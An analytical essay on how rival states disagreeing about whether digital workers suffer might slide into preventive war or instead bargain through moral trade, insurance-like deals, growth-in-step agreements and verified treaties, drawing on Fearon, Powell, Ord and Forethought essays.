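Even if P and Q knew everything about each other, they could face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one couldn't be trusted to keep it later. This can lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker in the future.

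Suppose P and Q bargain twice. Today they divide something worth 1. Later they make a final division of the rest of the future, which is worth *W*. If they fight today, the winner takes both. Q would win a war today with probability *p₁*. Its economy is growing faster than P's, so it would win a later war with a higher probability, *p₂*. A war reduces Q's payoff by *a* and P's by *b*, whenever it happens.

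If P attacks today, it can expect to get (1 − *p₁*)(1 + *W*) − *b*.

The best that P can hope for from peace depends on what Q would accept later. Q could give P the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. But once Q is stronger, it won't accept less of the future than it could expect from fighting, which is *p₂W* − *a*. That leaves P with at most (1 − *p₂*)*W* + *a*. P therefore attacks today if

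(1 − p₁)(1 + W) − b > 1 + (1 − p₂)W + a

which simplifies to

W(p₂ − p₁) > p₁ + a + b

Suppose Q's chance of winning would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. P attacks if *W* is greater than 1.75.

| Value of the future (W) | What P can expect from attacking today | Best peace P can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 1.75 | 1.275 | 1.275 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
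| 10 | 5.40 | 2.10 |

These figures assume that Q will later take no more than it has to, which makes peace more likely. If Q instead took as much as it could without provoking P to fight, P would attack at any *W* above 1.25.

With *W* at 3, both states would still prefer an equal split of everything to war, since the split would give them 2 each and they could expect only 1.9 each from fighting. But Q's half of the future would be worth only 1.5, and by then Q could expect 2.6 from a war, so it would gain by breaking the deal. Even if Q's present leaders were sincere in their promise, P would have to consider whether their successors would keep it.

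In this example, P attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once Q is stronger, which is the fear Fearon stresses in declining states. P might be quite sure that Q's army would never cross the border and still expect Q to fill the solar system with workers that P believes are in pain.

Lock-in makes *W* larger. In ordinary politics, the loser of a dispute can hope to recover and reopen the question, and the winner can't be sure its victory will last. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 a year. If both governments expect the next outcome to hold for only a year, *W* is about 1 and P stays at peace. If they expect it to hold for ever, and value each year 5 per cent less than the one before, *W* is 19. Both governments only have to believe that the outcome will be permanent, so P could start a war over an outcome that would never have been locked in.

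The costs in the example are unrealistically low for a war between nuclear powers. With *W* at 10, P wouldn't attack if the two sides' costs added up to more than 3.5, and the costs of a nuclear war would probably be far higher. But the deterrent gets weaker as *W* rises. Someone who thinks the long-run future matters a thousand times as much as today's dispute will accept terrible losses to win it. A government that cares deeply about future generations, digital or human, could therefore be unusually dangerous if it believed that one settlement would bind them all.

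The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to risk a war, but it was not the only cause.

Powell shows that the speed of the change matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If Q gained its advantage over forty years, P could make a series of small concessions, none of them worth fighting a war over, whereas a two-year shift might leave P only one chance to act. This is a reason to worry about very rapid progress in AI, whatever the two governments believe about digital minds.

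### When a concession changes the balance of power

The workers are a source of Q's power as well as the subject of the quarrel. If Q gave them up, its economy would shrink and it would be less able to refuse P's next demand. Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid.

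P might have no further demands, but it would struggle to prove this. Once P had closed Q's most productive industry, some of P's citizens might want it to deal with Q's farms or treatment of prisoners.

Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose Q would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if P did. The difference is 0.3, so if the total cost of war is only 0.2, at least one side would do better by attacking, however they divided the prize. Fearon doubts that the problem is often this extreme. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking in 1914, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage still leaves less room for a deal, and AI that can break into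 computer networks might give the attacker such an advantage if the victim couldn't recover quickly.

### Can two states divide a moral question?

Some disputes may leave nothing to bargain over. The political scientist Monica Toft thinks a good deal of the violence since the Cold War came from issues the two sides couldn't divide, and from very long time horizons. Her main example is Russia's two wars in Chechnya. A nationalist may feel that losing any part of the homeland ruins the whole. Someone who expects an eternal reward may regard the costs of war as trivial, which in Fearon's model would leave almost no deals that both sides would accept. People who think they are deciding the whole future of intelligent life could reason similarly.

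Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible. States can add money to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link it to other issues. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts and avoid a war. Even a reign can be divided into years, though few people would suggest that two princes take turns on a throne, because their subjects wouldn't stand for it.

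Powell uses lotteries to argue that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a worldwide ban on the workers and no ban at all. Q would win a war 60 per cent of the time. The war would destroy a fifth of the value of winning, so fighting would be worth 0.48 to Q and 0.32 to P. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.6 to Q and 0.4 to P, so both would prefer it to war. But the loser would want to ignore the result. Powell compares this to non-binding arbitration and concludes that indivisibility is another kind of commitment problem.

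P and Q can divide their question more easily than this, since they could agree on a number of workers, a list of permitted designs, or a minimum standard of treatment. P would presumably prefer a thousand suffering workers to a million. But Powell's argument depends on the assumption that people care only about a deal's results, not about what kind of deal it is. P's citizens might find it obscene to draw lots over torture, even if they would accept the same odds in a war.

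### What happens when someone offers money

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to deals of this kind. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Some regarded an issue as sacred, meaning they would never trade it away for peace, however much their people gained. Among the settlers, 46 per cent treated keeping all of the Land of Israel as sacred. More than 80 per cent of the refugees treated the right of Palestinians to return to their former homes inside Israel as sacred.

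The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession, such as Israel leaving 99 per cent of the West Bank in the deal shown to settlers. The second added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred, with no practical gain for the people reading the deal. For example, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, though the basic deal already ruled out any refugees moving to Israel.

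People who opposed the concession but didn't regard the issue as sacred objected less when the deal included a material benefit. The same benefit made those who did regard it as sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among Palestinian students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so they don't seem to have treated it as a sign of good faith about the rest of the agreement.

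The deals were hypothetical, and being angry at a survey question is very different from voting against a treaty or joining a militia. But the pattern appeared in all three groups, among people with a great deal at stake. A technology can also become sacred. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran as saying that material offers can backfire in the same way over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first.

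This complicates Fearon's suggestion that states can use money to divide almost anything. If Q offered P ten billion dollars a year to stop complaining, P's abolitionists would probably see an attempt to buy their silence about torture. Q might make more progress by apologising for past treatment, or by publicly admitting that its workers may matter morally. That admission could cause problems for Q, since its courts or its own abolitionists might take it seriously. P could also recognise something Q regards as sacred, such as Q's right to govern itself.

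People sometimes compromise on what they once thought beyond compromise. German Catholics and Protestants did so in 1648, but only after thirty years of war.

### Threats against AI projects

A state that feared its rival's AI could attack the AI project without starting a full-scale war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten such attacks whenever a rival makes a bid for dominance. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers everyone, because it may lose control of the AI or use it to rule everyone else. Its rivals could secretly interfere with the training of its models or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the major AI powers are already close to it. To make the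 stand-off safer, they propose that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and say clearly how they would respond to each provocation.

People seriously considered preventive attacks at least twice in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could rise further, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, so these examples show that fear of a rising rival can make respectable people consider an attack, but not that it usually leads to one.

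Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The lack of a threshold seems especially serious because an AI project may move from ordinary research to a bid for dominance without anyone noticing, whereas nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch.

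Cyberattacks need less force, and AI will probably make them cheaper. But Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether one could stop a national AI programme. Q might restore its files and start again a few months later.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This second reassurance already looks weaker, since Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in November. Rendall and colleagues also accept that a government might risk nuclear war, as the Americans did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They worry about Taiwan too, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war neither side planned.

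Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways in which such a war might start and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Surprisingly, they found that a state seems more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the preventive war example, because a state with a monopoly may be at the height of its power and expect to lose its advantage soon. So if Q reached advanced AI first, Q might be more likely to attack than P.

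### What leaders would have to believe

All these calculations depend on what leaders think AI can do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, and doubts that American companies could keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies. But influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share this doubt won't be frightened by an American project, however much they know about it, because they expect it to fail.

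This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Discussing a later RAND report on preventive attack, the AI research newsletter Import AI asks whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become. An informed government can prepare for the danger, but it may also decide to attack. Import AI notes that withholding the information sounds crazy, and it probably is, since leaders would likely find out later, with less time to think.

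Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger will come during a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives. A faster and more open race might be safer, because states would learn sooner where they stood. Such a race could reduce miscalculation, but by Powell's reasoning it would make the commitment problem worse, because power would shift further before the rivals could adjust their bargain.

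In the same collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival a reason to prefer peace, perhaps by sharing technology. Retaliation is a poor answer to sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it or even that it was sabotage. Mueller has since proposed a different approach with David Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. If P could protect itself well enough to survive Q's rise, it would have less to gain from attacking early. But this would do nothing for Q's workers, and P might still want to fight for them.

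P's moral cause would also make threats of sabotage less useful. A threat works best if the other side knows how to avoid having it carried out. If P threatened sabotage only to stop a bid for dominance, Q could stay safe by slowing its most advanced research. But if Q suspected that P also wanted to destroy its ordinary data centres, for the sake of the workers inside, slowing down would not keep it safe. Q would then have more reason to hide its work and finish as quickly as possible.

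## What could rival states gain by bargaining over values?

Threats of sabotage could backfire, so P might do better to offer Q something. The two governments can make a deal over digital workers without agreeing about them, as long as they care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees.

### How moral opponents can both gain

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat, because he thinks animals don't matter morally and finds meat slightly more convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither has changed the other's mind, yet both think the deal has made the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences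 in moral views.

Direct opponents can trade too. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Because the gifts would roughly cancel out and both people think well of Oxfam, they give it the $2,000 instead. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, notes more generally that such exchanges can turn a zero-sum contest into one that benefits both sides. Similarly, if P spends a billion dollars a year urging other countries to ban digital workers and Q spends a billion urging them not to, both could spend the money on curing a disease instead.

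Legislators often make moral trades, swapping a vote on one bill for a vote on another, but the practice is rare elsewhere. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. A site for cancelling out opposing political donations appeared in 2012 but closed before arranging any trades, and Ord suspects that legal doubts were the reason.

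A trade has to leave both sides better off, and sometimes no simple option does. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by joining forces, though each would rather work alone than on the other's project. They could take turns or toss a coin. One could also join the other's project in return for a donation to a favourite charity, which usually suits both better than a coin toss.

### What P and Q could exchange

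Today people often trade because they expect different things to happen, as when one investor sells a share that another thinks will rise. In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this reason for trading to fade once everyone has excellent AI advice. People would still want different things. One group might want planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. They might also differ over where they want resources, how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept.

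P and Q could gain from bargaining if they differ in how much they care about distant places and times. Suppose Q's citizens mainly want to be prosperous at home, while P wants as few suffering minds as possible anywhere. Q could keep using its workers on Earth and promise never to use them in space. If 99 per cent of all the workers would eventually have been in space, P would have prevented 99 per cent of what it fears, and Q's citizens might hardly notice the loss. Similarly, if Q cares most about the next twenty years and P about the next thousand, Q could keep its present workers for twenty years and then retire every design that P objects to.

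A single use of resources can also serve two moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. Their example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would please people who value only pleasure as well as people who value wisdom. Suppose P and Q have 100 units of some resource. If they split it evenly and each uses its half as it thinks best, each gets 50 units of value. If they instead devote all 100 units to a joint use that each considers 80 per cent as good as its own favourite, each gets 80. The joint use beats the split whenever both sides rate it above 50 per cent. It can at most double what each side gets, because neither side can rate it above its own favourite.

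For P and Q, the obvious hybrid good is a worker that is nearly as productive as Q's present ones and that P is nearly certain can't suffer. Suppose Q's industry earns 100 a year, redesigning the workers would cut this to 90, and P would pay up to 30 a year to end the risk of suffering. Any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both governments better off, just as any division within Fearon's bargaining range is better for both than war. P's citizens would have less reason to feel insulted than in the earlier example, where Q was buying P's silence, because P would now be paying to end the practice. Q's citizens, though, might resent being paid to do what P considers decent.

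P would also have to believe that Q wouldn't have redesigned its workers anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and considers it harder to establish than ordinary trust that the other side is keeping its word. Inspectors can check what Q is doing, but not what it would have done without the money, which Q itself may not know.

Worse, payment can encourage the practice it is meant to end. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Q could license a cruel new design because it expected P to pay for the design's withdrawal. Ord isn't very worried, since people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. But P may stop too late if Q has already built the workers. P could reduce the danger by paying Q to abandon only those designs it was using before the talks began.

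Moral trades can also look bad to outsiders. A third government might think it wrong to engineer contented servants at all, and would conclude that P had induced Q to commit a second wrong.

### Insuring against defeat

P and Q could also bargain over the future before either knows who will control it. Fin Moorhouse works through such a deal between the United States and China in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). He compares it to home insurance, which can benefit both the homeowner and the insurer, but only if they agree to it before either knows whether lightning will strike the house.

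In Moorhouse's example, one of two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they make a deal. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers know the odds, which are even. Each also values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If *r* is the amount of resources, its value is

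u(r) = log₁₀(r)

Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so an even gamble is worth 2 on average. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2. Each power should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble, and an even split would give each of them 5,000.

Now suppose P and Q are the two powers, and Q is more likely to win.

| Q's chance of winning | Least Q would accept | Least P would accept | Left to share |
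|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless the result is certain, some deal is better for both sides than the gamble. Both prefer an even split to the gamble as long as Q's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

Overconfidence can cause wars, but P and Q could both be quite overconfident and still accept the even split. If each believed it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would demand only 3,981 units, so there would still be enough for both. The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that one side is certain to dominate without a deal. If nuclear weapons or easy copying would let both powers survive anyway, each already has much of the security the deal offers.

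### When no amount is enough

Logarithmic values are close to satiable, meaning a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils them. A state with linear values gains as much from each added unit as from the last. If both states have linear values, an even chance of getting either 10,000 units or 1 unit is worth 5,000.5 units to each. Together they would demand 10,001 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide, so the huge surplus disappears.

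They would still want to avoid the losses from a contest. If fighting or racing would destroy a tenth of the winner's prize, the gamble would be worth 4,500.5 units to each side. That would leave a surplus of 999 units to share, only about a tenth of the surplus in Moorhouse's example.

A deal can do much better if just one side has linear values. Suppose P's values are linear and Q's are logarithmic. With even odds, P would accept no less than 5,000.5 units and Q no less than 100, which leaves almost 4,900 to share. They could agree on 8,000 for P and 2,000 for Q, and each would be much better off than with the gamble. Q would in effect be buying insurance from P, because it would take fewer units than the gamble would give it on average in return for a guaranteed share.

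P and Q may differ in roughly this way. P's moral concern looks linear, because the millionth worker's suffering is as bad as the first's. Q would be easier to satisfy if it mainly wants its citizens to live comfortably. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small fraction of the resources of space could almost completely satisfy many such views, so everyone else would give up very little to satisfy them. But they also expect people who become very rich to turn to whatever they never get enough of, which could be building shrines to themselves or making blissful copies of themselves as easily as doing good. Q might therefore be easier to bargain with before it becomes rich.

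States with similar values can have less to trade than states with different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god deserves it, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, while either could make a useful deal with Claudia. Likewise, P might find it harder to bargain with an ally that also wants to fill space with happy digital minds, but has a different idea of happiness, than with Q. P and the ally would each want every star for their own version, whereas Q might be content with a few.

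### Betting on the answer

Even two states with linear values can gain from bargaining if they want resources in different circumstances. In Moorhouse's example, a moral claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Ava thinks resources can do a hundred times more good if the claim is true, while Ben values them equally either way. Each will have 50 units of resources whether or not the claim is true.

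The same numbers apply to P and Q if P takes Ava's place and the claim is that Q's workers suffer. If the workers do suffer, P could use extra resources to rescue them. Q agrees to give P all 50 of its units if the workers turn out to suffer, and P agrees to give Q 6 units if they don't.

| | P's resources | Q's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Workers suffer (10%) | 100 | 0 |
| Workers don't suffer (90%) | 44 | 56 |

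Q's average holding rises slightly, from 50 units to 50.4. By P's own measure, the expected value of its resources rises from 545 to about 1,040. That value can't rise much further, because P can at most double what it holds in the case it cares about, however much it cares.

No real government would risk being left with nothing, so P and Q would have to bet much less. They would also need a judge to decide who had won. Moorhouse suggests choosing an AI model that both sides roughly trust, agreeing on the exact question in advance, and cancelling the bet if the model can't reach a conclusion. But the bet would give each side a strong reason to influence the judge. If P stood to gain half of everything if the judge found that there was suffering, Q would doubt any research that P had funded.

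### Goods that everyone values a little

Most people care somewhat about things that don't benefit them, such as ending poverty in distant countries. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, though few want it enough to pay for it alone. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) that funding such goods together could produce much larger gains than hybrid goods could, even among people with linear values.

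In one thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. Acting separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each person gets a million galaxies of civilisations instead of one galaxy of their own simulations, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

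The benefit depends on how many parties take part. If *N* parties with equal resources each value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their own favourite, switching pays when

N × m > 1

If P and Q are the only parties, each has to value the shared good more than half as much as its own project for both to gain from pooling their resources. Two superpowers would therefore gain little from this kind of deal unless they already wanted nearly the same things. The threshold falls as more parties join, and with a million people it is one in a million. Two hundred equal countries could all gain even if each valued the shared good only 1 per cent as much as its own project, since the pooled effort would be worth 200 × 0.01 = 2 times as much to each as working alone.

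For this reason, Davidson and colleagues favour spreading power widely and having governments that can tax people to pay for what they jointly want. Moral trade is another reason to worry about a dominant state. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that if power is concentrated, there will probably be fewer value systems among the people who shape the future.

Taxation matters because everyone would rather let others pay. If a contract among a million people needs every signature, one refusal defeats it, but if it needs only 90 per cent, each person can hope that enough others will sign. Davidson and colleagues worry that people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. P and Q would have less trouble with free-riding, since each would know that the deal depended on its own contribution, but they have no common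 government to tax them.

People might also cooperate on a shared goal that isn't good. Davidson and colleagues mention that people might unite to punish wrongdoers excessively. They also point out that a nationalist who values national benefits a hundred times as much as universal ones would gain more by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth. P's citizens might similarly prefer funding monuments to P over funding projects that benefit everyone.

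### Why threats favour whoever cares less

Whatever makes moral trade possible also makes extortion possible. If P will make concessions to prevent suffering, Q can threaten to cause some. Both sides of a trade think it improves the world, but Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that the victim of a threat thinks the world is worse because the threat was made, whether or not the victim gives in.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob cares only about his money and thinks one payment will end the matter, he should pay when he thinks she is more than 10 per cent likely to press it. But once he refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she has to convince him beforehand that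 she would do it anyway.

Q could do something similar with its workers. If Q thinks they feel nothing, it would lose almost nothing by reprogramming a billion of them to show every sign of agony, so its threat to do so would be believable. P, which thinks the agony may be real, might give up a great deal to prevent it. P could threaten something Q cares about in return, such as its trade, but carrying out that threat would usually hurt P as well.

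In his essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano describes an extreme case in which a minority has 1 per cent of the world's resources and the ability to destroy the world. It has only that 1 per cent to lose, while everyone else has 99 per cent. If the majority thinks there is a one in five chance that the minority will carry out its threat, giving up almost 20 per cent of the world to remove the danger looks like a good bargain. So a group that doesn't much mind what happens to the world can gain far more influence than its wealth would bring it.

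Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a few executed threats could ruin an otherwise good future, because some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things needed to outweigh them. Decent people may also refuse to make threats and so lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that rival groups would agree on laws to prevent this. They add that there is little public research on threats, partly because people fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

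P could pass a law against paying to stop any cruelty that began after a certain date. If Q believed that P would keep to the law, Q would have no financial reason to start a new cruelty. But if Q tested the law by starting one, P would have to watch what it believed was torture and do nothing, and P's voters might demand that it pay.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two states can want a deal, make no threats, and still fail to reach one because each thinks a different deal is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Someone who wants the largest total will choose B, and someone who wants the worse-off player to do as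 well as possible will choose S. Someone who wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs will let a shared coin toss decide, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

These rules can divide the same future very differently. The table applies each rule to Moorhouse's example with a 90 per cent chance that Q will win. It assumes that the two states can divide the 10,000 units however they like and that they measure their gains on the logarithmic scale.

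| What the rule maximises | Q gets | P gets |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides' total gain | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The product of their gains | about 8,850 | about 1,150 |
| The smaller of their gains | about 9,994 | about 6 |

Both states would prefer any of these to the gamble. The last rule sounds the most egalitarian but leaves P with almost nothing, because it gives each side about two and a half times the least it would accept, and P is desperate enough to accept very little. P's negotiators could sincerely defend the first rule, and Q's the last.

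AI negotiators may not solve this problem. Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents separately, then paired them in games. Most agents cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In games like the one with B and S, agents with the same fairness rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents with different rules did much worse. The researchers then built agents that could switch between rules. These agents failed only when the two players had no acceptable rule in common, but a stubborn partner could exploit them by accepting only the rule it preferred.

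The games were tiny, and today's AI systems could at least discuss which rule to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent negotiators might fail, because any method of choosing a rule also favours one side. It also cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Western university students typically offered between 42 and 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. If P's AI learned to reject any offer below 45 per cent and Q's learned that 30 per cent was generous, both could do what their governments wanted and still fail to reach a deal.

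### Should they bargain now or wait?

Negotiators can agree on a fair rule more easily when they don't know which rule will favour their country. They have less reason to fight over the choice and may care more about avoiding a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks people developing AI today may be better placed to settle such questions than the more capable systems or AI-assisted humans who come later.

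Moorhouse gives a mathematical reason to bargain early. Suppose the odds between P and Q are even today, and next year both will learn that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Today they have a surplus of 9,800 units to share beyond what each would demand. Next year they will have only 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. Moorhouse shows more generally that, under his assumptions, waiting to learn more about the odds can only reduce the expected surplus. The leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side could offer it a larger share for signing now and still benefit.

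But a government that signs early may not yet know what it wants. Moorhouse notes that we don't let children sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason. The government might later realise that its reasons for signing were bad from the start, unlike an insurance customer whose house never burns down, who has lost money but made no mistake. Moorhouse also cites Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

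Better AI might shorten the wait less than one would hope. Stefan Torges of Forethought argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". P's citizens might read every study of digital minds in a month and still need to live alongside such minds for years before knowing how they want to treat them.

Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. A deal could be limited to, say, a tenth of each side's future resources. It could include a clause that cancels it if an AI model both sides had agreed on later finds that one side badly misjudged the terms. It could also expire. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would prove. But if P and Q knew they would renegotiate in twenty years, each might spend those years racing to be the stronger party by then.

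Dividing the future might also be the wrong goal. In a discussion of Moorhouse's essay *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the commenter OscarD warned that two powers expanding into space could threaten each other, fight, or waste resources by competing for them. OscarD would prefer that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence that aims at the good. The two governments would first have to agree on what "the good" meant, or on how the system should find out.

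Moorhouse considers limiting early deals to who owns what, so that both sides could change their minds later about what to do with their shares. This would suit Q better than P, since an even split would protect P from defeat but do nothing for the workers in Q's half. P would also want the deal to cover their treatment, but nobody yet knows enough about digital suffering to write good rules. The two states could agree now on which tests to use and what Q would change if its workers failed, while Q still expected the workers to pass.

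## Could a bargain between rivals be made to hold?

Suppose P and Q agree on how to test Q's workers for suffering and what Q will change if the tests find it. By the time the results come in, Q may be so much stronger than P that it can ignore them. This is the commitment problem again, and no court has authority over both states to solve it. P and Q could instead grow at the same pace and punish each other's small breaches, inspect each other's computers, or build an AI that enforces the treaty against them both.

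### Growing in step

A large promise is easier to keep if the two sides divide it into many small ones. In its essay on early agreements, Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion, keeping the balance between them roughly as it was when they signed. If Q built more data centres than its share allowed, P would retaliate. Q would then have to weigh what it gained from one breach against all the benefits of later cooperation it would lose.

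A bargain between rivals can hold only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 3 to Q, each year of secret cheating is worth 5, and each year after P discovers the cheating is worth 1. Q values each year 10 per cent less than the one before.

| Years before P finds out | Value to Q of cheating | Value to Q of keeping the deal |
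|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 30 |

Q does better by keeping the deal unless it can hide cheating for about seven years. If Q valued each year less than half as much as the one before, it would cheat even if P found out after a year. If one year of cheating made Q strong enough to take 5 a year forever, whatever P did, cheating would be worth 50 and the deal would fail.

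The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals in roughly this way through the SALT and START treaties, which they checked with satellites and on-site inspections. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from a first strike. Forethought thinks two AI powers might similarly each leave the other a way to disable its systems.

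AI fits the conditions less well than missiles do, because a state might be able to secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. Small differences in growth also matter more when growth is fast. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 per cent a year while the other grew by 100 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years.

A threat to retaliate is also hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. Forethought suggests handing the decision to an AI that would retaliate even when doing so no longer made sense. The Soviet Union had a crude version called Dead Hand, which was meant to launch nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. An AI could match its response to the size of the breach. A state could even give an AI the power to damage the state's own economy if its government broke the deal.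 But P would still have to check that Q's device did what Q claimed.

### What inspectors could find

Any of these arrangements needs inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that states' ability to make an agreement at all may depend on whether they can verify it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper on the subject, inspectors would want to know where the AI chips are, what people use them for, and what the resulting AI can do. Each is harder to find out than the one before.

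Locating chips resembles accounting for warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible treaty under which every advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier and states would report where each one was. States could keep the chips only at declared sites such as factories, data centres and storage facilities. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips that were at undeclared sites or lacked the required features, and would not worry about small numbers.

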